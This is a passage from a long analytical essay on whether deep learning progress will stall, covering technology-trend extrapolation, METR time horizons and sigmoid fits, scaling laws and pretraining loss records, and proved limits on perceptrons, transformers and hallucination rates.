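Dreyfus answered with a parody. He imagined a fifteenth-century alchemist who admits that his results are modest but urges his colleagues to keep looking for the philosopher's stone, since nobody has proved that they won't find it. The alchemist's premise is true, because nobody in the fifteenth century knew enough about matter to prove that chemical methods cannot turn lead into gold. Physicists eventually made gold from lead, but only by changing atomic nuclei.

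The lack of a proven limit is evidence that no limit exists only if people have searched in a way that would probably have found one. In 1963 hardly anyone had searched. Six years later, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* showed that an early type of neural network could solve only very limited kinds of problem. Far more people have studied deep learning since then, so the lack of an agreed limit is stronger evidence today than it was in 1963. How much stronger depends on whether theorists have the tools to recognise a limit if there is one.

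The burden of proof also depends on the claim. Anyone who says that deep learning will never match people, or that it certainly will, needs to give an argument. Someone who gives both outcomes a substantial probability is claiming much less and needs less support. If nobody who expects progress to stop could meet Alexander's demand, that would remove one reason for expecting a stop, but it would not show that progress will continue or change anyone else's uncertainty.

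His demand is more convincing as advice about preparation. If AI at some level would be dangerous, a government doesn't need proof that AI will reach that level before it takes precautions, just as a town doesn't need proof of a flood before it builds a flood wall. This reason for taking the possibility seriously applies whether the probability is 20 per cent or 90.

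## How well do technology trends extrapolate, and what keeps this one going?

Researchers have tested how well technology trends extrapolate by making forecasts using only the data available at some past date, then comparing them with what happened. Béla Nagy and colleagues did this in 2013 with the costs of 62 technologies. Two simple rules gave the best forecasts. Under a general form of Moore's law, the cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by the same percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes Nagy and colleagues' conclusion that Wright's law did best but Moore's law was "not far behind". They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, and the square root of the error grew by about 2.5 per cent for each further year of the forecast. The two rules perform almost equally well because production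 tends to grow exponentially too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule overshoots, the other usually does as well, by much the same amount.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by its usual amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the cost carries on from its new level and doesn't drift back to the old line. If someone estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and forecasts h years ahead, the average squared error is:

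(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The unit is the square of the technology's typical yearly shock. The term h comes from shocks accumulating. The term h²/m comes from slightly misjudging the slope, an error that grows the further ahead the forecast goes. With m = 5, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and nine times as large at 20 years.

Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size because years of fast and slow progress tend to come in runs. Beyond 11 years, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast.

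This is encouraging for people who extrapolate, but the sample favours them. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They judged this from each technology's whole history, so a forecaster halfway through that history could not have made the same selection. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so a trend as fast as AI's may be harder to predict. Most of the data are costs of something that stays roughly the same, such as a kilowatt-hour, whereas AI ability has no natural unit. Farmer and Lafond admit that even television sets fit badly, because they got better as well as cheaper.

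### Plateaus that forecasters called too early

A common objection to extrapolating AI trends is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that start out exponential and then flatten. Scott Alexander accepts this in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, but he collects forecasts that put the flattening too soon. The United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates were about to level off, but they kept falling. The *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed solar installations leveling off, but they kept growing. (The International Energy Agency, which publishes it, has replied that these were scenarios based on existing policies, not forecasts.) Alexander's examples show that experts with good data can repeatedly predict a plateau too early, but he picked them to make a point, so they don't show how often this happens.

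His main example is about AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes. METR reported in 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

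In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed that this growth was exponential. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's scores for 15 models that had each been among the best of their time. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. A sigmoid of this kind is symmetrical, so its height at the inflection point is half its ceiling. METR had scored the models released around that date at under two hours, so the fitted curve levels off below four hours.

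The curve had already failed when the paper appeared on 9 February 2026. The newest model in the paper's data was GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out a few days after that model, and METR estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, had discussed that figure in early January. Later in February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. The 95 per cent range was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because the tasks had become too easy to measure the model well, but even 6 hours is above the curve's ceiling.

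The sigmoid's fit was also less impressive than it looked. Ge and colleagues reported that it fit METR's scores with far less error than METR's exponential did, but they measured the error in minutes. On that scale, the few latest models account for nearly all of the total error, and a curve can be wrong about GPT-2 by a factor of ten with almost no effect on the total. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the scores, where an error of a given proportion counts equally for every model. The sigmoid also had an extra adjustable parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

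By early 2026 the trend had sped up to a doubling about every three and a half months, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The same discussion notes that the horizons for 50 and 80 per cent success rates no longer moved in step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also found that the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI strongly overall, but only weakly for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, roughly the range that models crossed between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An increase in the horizon within that range may not represent the same improvement as an equal increase elsewhere.

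### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

The Wharton fit failed for a reason that applies to any attempt to find the top of a sigmoid from its lower part. A sigmoid with ceiling L, growth rate r and midpoint T has this height at time t:

L / (1 + e^(−r(t − T)))

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the height is almost exactly:

(L × e^(−rT)) × e^(rt)

This is an ordinary exponential. Early data can reveal the growth rate r and the value of the first bracket, but not L and T separately, because a high ceiling that comes late and a low ceiling that comes soon can give the same bracket.

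Two quantities might both start at about 1 and double every year at first. One has a ceiling of 1,024 and reaches half of it in year 10, while the other has a ceiling about a thousand times higher and reaches half of it in year 20.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,024 | Ceiling of 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 819 | 4,080 |
| 15 | 993 | 31,775 |

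In year 5 the two curves differ by 3 per cent, too little to detect in data as noisy as METR's. Even in year 10, when the lower curve is already at its inflection, they differ only by a factor of two, and METR's range for Opus 4.6 was much wider than that. So a good exponential fit also doesn't prove that no ceiling is near. Ge and colleagues are right that it is "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone".

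### Trends that stopped

Processor clock speeds followed one of the most reliable trends in technology until their growth slowed sharply. Intel's 386 ran at 16 megahertz in 1985, and by the end of 2004 its Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, more than 200 times faster. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips reached only about 6 gigahertz. For decades, smaller transistors had needed less voltage, so chips could run faster without getting hotter. By the mid-2000s, engineers could not lower the voltage much further because the transistors leaked too much current, so running chips faster made them hotter.

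Some people saw this coming. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned that if the trend continued, within a few years chips would give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. Unlike the premature forecasts of a plateau, his warning was based on a known cause that would get worse at a known rate.

Chipmakers responded by putting several processors on each chip. Training a neural network involves a vast number of similar calculations that can run side by side, so the computation available for it kept growing long after clock speeds stalled. Someone who correctly forecast the end of rising clock speeds would still have been badly wrong to conclude that computers were about to stop improving. The airspeed record, by contrast, has stood since 1976 because no new type of engine replaced the last one.

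Ge and colleagues offer a second model that captures this pattern. They treat a language model's ability as the product of two components, the base model and the reasoning that developers train into it afterwards, each of which follows its own sigmoid. They also prove that the product of any number of sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as the components level off one after another, and stops growing once the last one has levelled off.

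Suppose three components each double a system's ability every year until they level off. Together they multiply ability by eight each year. As they level off one by one, growth falls to fourfold, then to twofold, and then stops. To keep growth at eightfold, researchers must introduce a new component whenever an old one levels off. If they do, the overall trend looks like one smooth exponential, even though no single component sustains it. Evidence that one component is flattening therefore doesn't show that the trend will end, but extrapolating the trend means betting on inventions that nobody has made yet.

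In this model, the base model's midpoint falls in November 2024 and reasoning's in June 2026. The forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then level off. Whether forecasting this leveling off was reasonable depends on what had been driving the progress.

### What more computing power buys

Computing power is the easiest driver to measure. According to Epoch AI (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, because developers use more and better chips and train for longer. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year.

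Early research on scaling laws found that this spending bought steady but small improvements. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's loss fell as a power of the computation C used to train it, provided that developers divided the computation sensibly between a larger model and longer training:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

To find what it takes to halve the loss, let k be the factor by which computation must grow. Then k^(−0.05) = 1/2, so:

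k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 = 1,048,576

Cutting the loss by 10 per cent takes about eight times as much computation, cutting it by 20 per cent takes about 87 times as much, and halving it takes about a million times as much. Returns diminish steeply, but this law has no plateau, because each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by the same 11 per cent.

The law also describes a particular way of training models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of the company's earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Training Chinchilla took about as much computation as training Gopher, and it performed clearly better. Developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used. Researchers who extended the 2020 curve would have missed this gain, because the curve was based on the old way of training.

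### The limits that researchers expected

Two well-known forecasts from this period predicted trouble by about now. Neil Thompson and colleagues examined more than 1,000 research papers for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) and concluded that progress "along current lines" was rapidly becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. In a magazine article the next year, they estimated that halving an image classifier's error rate took more than 500 times the computation, and that cutting the error on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to 5 per cent would cost about $100 billion.

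Nobody has spent $100 billion on ImageNet, so that figure was never tested. The best published systems reached about 9 per cent error, on a benchmark where roughly 6 per cent of the labels are wrong, and researchers moved on to other problems. The broader warning has held up less well, because companies spent far more than seemed plausible in 2020 and the lines of research changed. Thompson and colleagues were right that continued progress would need more efficient methods, but they were too pessimistic about whether researchers would find them.

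The other forecast was about data. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026, and two years later they revised this to some time between 2026 and 2032. By then the idea that scaling would hit a wall was popular. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines in late 2024 that scaling was dead, and disappointment with OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

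The forecast was right that the supply of human writing is finite, but wrong to treat the amount of text as a fixed measure of how much a model could learn. Developers learned to use that writing better and to produce more training material themselves. Language models now write training text for other models, and in reinforcement learning a model produces its own material by attempting problems. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* summarises a small-scale comparison of training recipes from 2019 to 2025, in which data accounted for most of the improvement in text prediction and changes to the models for less.

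### The loss record of 2026

Until recently, outsiders could only guess whether pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, was still improving. Then OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the loss of each of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's code kept out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40 per cent, and the 0.76 of GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, to 47 per cent.

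In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of the figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. That same month, Ge and colleagues published their claim that base models had passed their inflection in 2024. They were right that base models had been improving slowly, but the slowdown was temporary.

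Nobody has established why the slope changed, and the change could be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that explanation, but he notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might distort comparisons between older and newer models.

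*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong comment, gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, part of the curve is steep because a backlog of research took effect together, and a forecaster should not expect the slope to last. The loss fell by an average of about 0.057 a year over the four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

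Anthropic's figures help to choose between these explanations. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI by publishing his company's own loss record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post by 机器之心, lists the values. The loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 by November for an unreleased model, a rate of 0.043 a year. The two companies used different tests, so their loss levels aren't comparable, but the changes in pace are informative. Anthropic's rate of progress about doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. Because a second company also sped up on its own test, the acceleration is unlikely to be purely an artefact. The much smaller change at Anthropic fits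 the idea that OpenAI was catching up.

Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. The next table shows it alongside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 (OpenAI's test) | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
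| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's test) | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index because OpenAI trained it to reason. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored lower than both reasoning models, o1 and o3. This explains how GPT-4.5 could disappoint people while the scaling law still held. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that with pretraining loss held constant, models with public weights have gained ability about half as fast as their overall trend, though he isn't sure the same is true of the leading companies' models.

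So at least two components have been growing at different times, much as in the second Wharton model. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, sees the same pattern in the index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which may mean that Anthropic arrived at the same technique later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the first reasoning models on most of its measures but none on WeirdML, a benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not targeted such conditions in their reinforcement learning.

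The levelling-off that the Wharton model projected for the second half of 2026 has not happened. Anthropic's best score on the index rose from 169.9 in June to 186.3 in November. Five months is a short time, but those are the months in which the model projected a plateau.

### Better algorithms

Computing power explains less of this progress than the size of the data centres suggests. In December 2025 Anson Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on a common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which let them compare old and new models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. They estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a sixth each year.

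Kaplan likewise writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. He discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, at about 2 × 10^25. Those Claude models therefore used less than five times GPT-4's computation, whereas fivefold growth every year would have multiplied it by more than a hundred. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in a post reported by 机器之心 that people often overestimate the computation needed to train the company's models. That is a reason for some caution about the fivefold trend itself.

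Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding a better algorithm takes many experiments. If the supply of chips stopped growing, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) modelled a slowdown in the growth of computing power and found that it would delay a one-week time horizon by two years. In a version of the model where extra computation yields less and less, the delay was seven years.

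### Too expensive, or impossible?

Progress could stop because the next step is too expensive or because deep learning can't achieve it. Only the second would be the kind of capability ceiling that matters to the pessimist's deductive argument.

Cost can put a goal out of reach even when a network could achieve it. Under the 2020 law, a developer who starts with a $100 million training run needs a million times as much computation to halve the loss. If computation grows fivefold a year and costs grow 3.5-fold, this takes 8.6 years and the final run costs nearly $5 trillion, which no company could pay. If better algorithms also make each operation six times as effective every year, the same improvement takes about four years and the final run costs around $16 billion, which is enormous but conceivable. (The sixfold figure comes from benchmark scores rather than loss, so this is only an illustration.)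 Cheaper chips or better algorithms can therefore bring such a goal within reach.

A limit set by the method would remain however much anyone spent. Loss curves do have something like this, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect predictor would have some loss left. Nobody knows how high this floor is, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki lists that among the problems with his measure. The floor's height affects forecasts a good deal. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 removes 8 per cent of the removable loss if the floor is zero, 23 per cent if it is 0.50, and 60 per cent if it is 0.66. As with the sigmoid, it is hard to tell these cases apart from the early part of the curve.

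But a model could become more capable even after its loss reaches the floor. It would predict code as well as the preceding text allows, which might take considerable skill, and reinforcement learning could still improve how it uses that skill. Nobody can infer a model's abilities from its loss, either. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

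If progress slows in the next few years, the timing alone will not show why. Investors might have stopped paying, as governments did with fast aircraft, or researchers might have temporarily run out of new components. To show that the method itself had reached a limit, someone would have to keep adding computation and data and find that a particular ability did not improve, or prove from the mathematics of neural networks that it could not.

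## What limits have been proved for neural networks?

Mathematicians and computer scientists have been proving limits on neural networks since the 1960s. Most of the proofs are correct, but each limit applies only under certain assumptions, and developers have avoided several of the limits by building systems that don't meet those assumptions.

### Perceptrons and odd numbers

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned only one layer of weights. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked what such a machine cannot compute, whatever its weights.

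The smallest example is "exclusive or" (XOR), where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. Getting all four cases right requires:

- inputs 0 and 0: 0 ≤ t
- inputs 1 and 0: a > t
- inputs 0 and 1: b > t
- inputs 1 and 1: a + b ≤ t

Adding the two middle lines gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last line. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

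XOR is the two-input case of parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s is odd. Minsky and Papert's general theorem covers perceptrons that also have fixed detectors between the inputs and the learned weights. Each detector can compute any function of the inputs it receives. They proved that such a perceptron can compute the parity of n inputs only if at least one detector receives all n.

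The proof uses the fact that shuffling the inputs doesn't change their parity. If some set of weights works, then the weighted total averaged over every shuffle also works, and this average depends only on how many inputs are 1. If no detector depends on more than k inputs, the average is a polynomial of degree at most k in that number. As the number of 1s goes from 0 to n, the right answer changes n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be n.

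A network with one hidden layer of ordinary units can compute whether the number of 1s in its input is odd. For XOR, one hidden unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and another outputs 1 if both are. The output unit subtracts the second value from the first. For n inputs, hidden unit number k outputs 1 if at least k inputs are 1, and the output unit adds up the hidden values with alternating weights of +1 and −1. If three inputs are 1, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the count is odd. Each of these hidden units receives every input, but a deeper network can combine values in pairs instead. Ten rounds of XOR on pairs can handle 1,024 inputs, with no unit receiving more than two values.

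Minsky and Papert knew that adding layers changed what a network could compute. They suspected that research on multilayer machines would be sterile, though they thought it was important to find out. That suspicion was wrong, although the theorem still holds. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used backpropagation to train networks with hidden layers on both XOR and parity.

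People are not much better than perceptrons at judging parity at a glance. Someone shown a hundred scattered dots has to count them to tell whether the number is odd.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, then updates all the lists in parallel, layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different tokens.

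Theorists study what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays the same for inputs of any length and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates can include threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Parity is in TC0 because the network with alternating weights doesn't need more layers as n grows.

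In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer which answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the network has a fixed number of layers and that, for an input of n tokens, each number inside it has at most about log n bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone uses in practice.

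*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains the idea behind such proofs. For each operation in a layer, the theorist designs a small circuit that gives the same result. Averaging many numbers, which attention requires, takes threshold gates. Joining these circuits gives a circuit for the layer, and stacking the layer circuits gives one for the whole transformer. Because the number of layers is fixed, the circuit's depth doesn't grow with the input.

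Suppose a transformer of this kind is given a list of shuffles of five cups and must work out where each cup ends up. It can't do this correctly for lists of every length unless TC0 equals a class called NC1. Under similar assumptions, such a transformer also can't tell whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another, solve systems of linear equations exactly, or check whether a given grammar allows a given sentence.

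The conditions matter because nobody has proved that these problems lie outside TC0. Most theorists believe they do, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still an open question whether TC0 contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The theorem also applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a model with many layers might handle 50 shuffles perfectly and fail at 5,000.

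Merrill and Sabharwal noted another exception. Their result doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as models do when they write out a chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much this adds to what a transformer can compute. The next table combines those results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

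| Steps written before answering an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

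The proofs that chain of thought adds so much power show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. At each step, the transformer writes a token recording the machine's state, the symbol written and the direction of the next move. To read the current square of the tape, it adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position, then looks back for the symbol last written there. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that a transformer can imitate any circuit of T gates in T steps, even if the transformer's internal numbers have only a fixed number of bits.

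Some of these proofs use slightly idealised versions of attention and the operations that rescale numbers between layers. However, Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with standard attention can also imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they can write. Real models have a maximum text length, and long chains of thought are slow and expensive.

Transformers can also get past the limit without chain of thought. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. Researchers have proved that these can carry out any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

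In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that the limit might reveal a weakness in scaling. Companies can train transformers on huge amounts of text because the calculations run in parallel, but this also limits how many steps each pass can perform in sequence. Any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits. Developers have since got round the problem by letting models work step by step when they answer, and reasoning models such as o1 became much better at planning as a result. But the 2023 theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and o1-preview still failed on most of the longest block-stacking puzzles.

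People face a limit roughly like the one on a single pass. A neuron takes several thousandths of a second to respond, so an answer within half a second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence, however many neurons work at once. Nobody could tell at a glance where the cups ended up after a list of 200 shuffles, though most people could work it out with a pencil and enough time.

### Errors that no model can avoid

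*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a hallucination as any answer that differs from the correct one. It proves that for any list of language models that a computer could generate, there is a set of correct answers on which every model in the list makes infinitely many mistakes. This holds regardless of how the models work or how much data they were trained on.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century. A table has a row for each model and a column for each question, and each cell holds that model's answer to that question. The correct answers are then chosen by going down the diagonal and changing each entry.

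| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | no |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 is wrong about question 2, and so on. To make each model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues allow answers longer than yes or no and choose a correct answer to question k that differs from the answers of all the first k models. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3 and every question after it. Further training doesn't help, because the list includes every model at every stage of its training.

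The theorem is sound, but its proof defines the correct answers in terms of the models' own answers, so that every model gets at least one wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, but this doesn't follow unless the questions people ask have correct answers of this kind. They also note that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside sources of knowledge.

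The same argument would apply to people if a computer could in principle predict each person's answer to every question. We could add everyone alive to the list and define the correct answers so that each person gets infinitely many wrong, but nobody would take this as a reason to distrust doctors.

The theorem also doesn't imply that errors are common. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from number 21 onwards gets infinitely many questions wrong, but users will see an error only about once in a million questions.

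Suzuki and colleagues proved that, given enough correct examples, some training method can make the probability of error arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question. Their method memorises the answers to all sufficiently short questions. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters, so nobody could train a useful model this way. The proof still implies that if a model often fabricates answers, the cause must be the data or the training method, not the diagonal argument.

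Xu and colleagues also list specific problems that take too long for any fast model. Writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2^n steps. For n = 50, a person writing one string a second would need about 36 million years. Another of their examples is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. No known method solves every case quickly, but engineers routinely use programs that solve cases with millions of variables. They can do this because the formulas in practice are usually much easier than the worst ones.

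### Facts that appear only once

To explain frequent errors, a theorem has to address how likely errors are. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate of fabrication for a model that has learned to imitate its training text well. The result concerns arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes that every statement in the training data is true and that no unseen statement looks more likely to be true than another.

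A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply a similar idea to the statements a model generates. Roughly, if we group together all the statements that the model generates equally often, a calibrated model produces statements from that group as often as they occur in real text. For a training set of n documents, they proved that with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

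rate of fabrication ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The share of facts seen once appears in the formula because it estimates how often the next fact will be new. A fact taken at random out of the training data is missing from the rest only if it appeared exactly once. If 20 per cent of the facts appeared once, about 20 per cent of further facts from the same source should be new. A calibrated model therefore has to produce unseen statements about 20 per cent of the time. Nearly all of these are false, because the model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous.

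The formula only works when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. It doesn't work for birthdays, for example, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. The third term is then 300/364, or 82 per cent, which more than cancels out the 20 per cent.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, improved the result and extended it to models that respond to questions and can say "I don't know". If each question has w wrong answers and there are N training examples, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

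error rate ≥ share of examples seen once − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

This gives a minimum error rate of 18 per cent for a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million birthday statements, 20 per cent of which concern people who appear only once. With a million statements, the minimum falls to about 8 per cent because the third term is larger.

They derived this from a more general result that compares generating statements with classifying them. We can use a language model to classify statements by accepting as true any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If the model accepts a false statement, it must also generate that statement fairly often. If it rejects a true one, it has given that statement too little probability, and in a calibrated model the missing probability must go to other unlikely statements, most of which are false. Classification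 errors therefore lead to generation errors, at about twice the rate when falsehoods greatly outnumber truths.

The same reasoning covers models that are too simple for a task. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two words before it. It should continue "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the model must give the same probabilities for the next word in each case, and on average it is wrong at least half the time. No trigram model can avoid this limit, but developers got past it by using models that take in more of the text.

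Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid fabrication by giving up calibration. They found that a model that often produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones even if it is not calibrated, and that more data alone will not prevent this. But they too assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which excludes facts a model can work out, such as that 572 is less than 120,523. Kalai and Vempala explicitly exempt such systematic facts, as well as facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of well-known books.

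### What happens when a model can decline?

These are all minimum rates of false statements, so a model can get below them by declining to answer. A model asked for the birthdays of 1,000 people it knows nothing about will get about 997 wrong if it has to name a date each time, but it will make no false statements if it always says "I don't know."

A calibrated model can't do this freely, because it has to decline to answer about as often as people do in its training text. People seldom write that they don't know a stranger's birthday. But pretraining produces this calibration, and developers can change a model's behaviour afterwards. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know". It never fabricates, and it isn't calibrated in their sense. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable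 only for base models, the models that come out of pretraining. OpenAI's figures fit this conclusion, since its smaller models fabricated much less when they declined more often.

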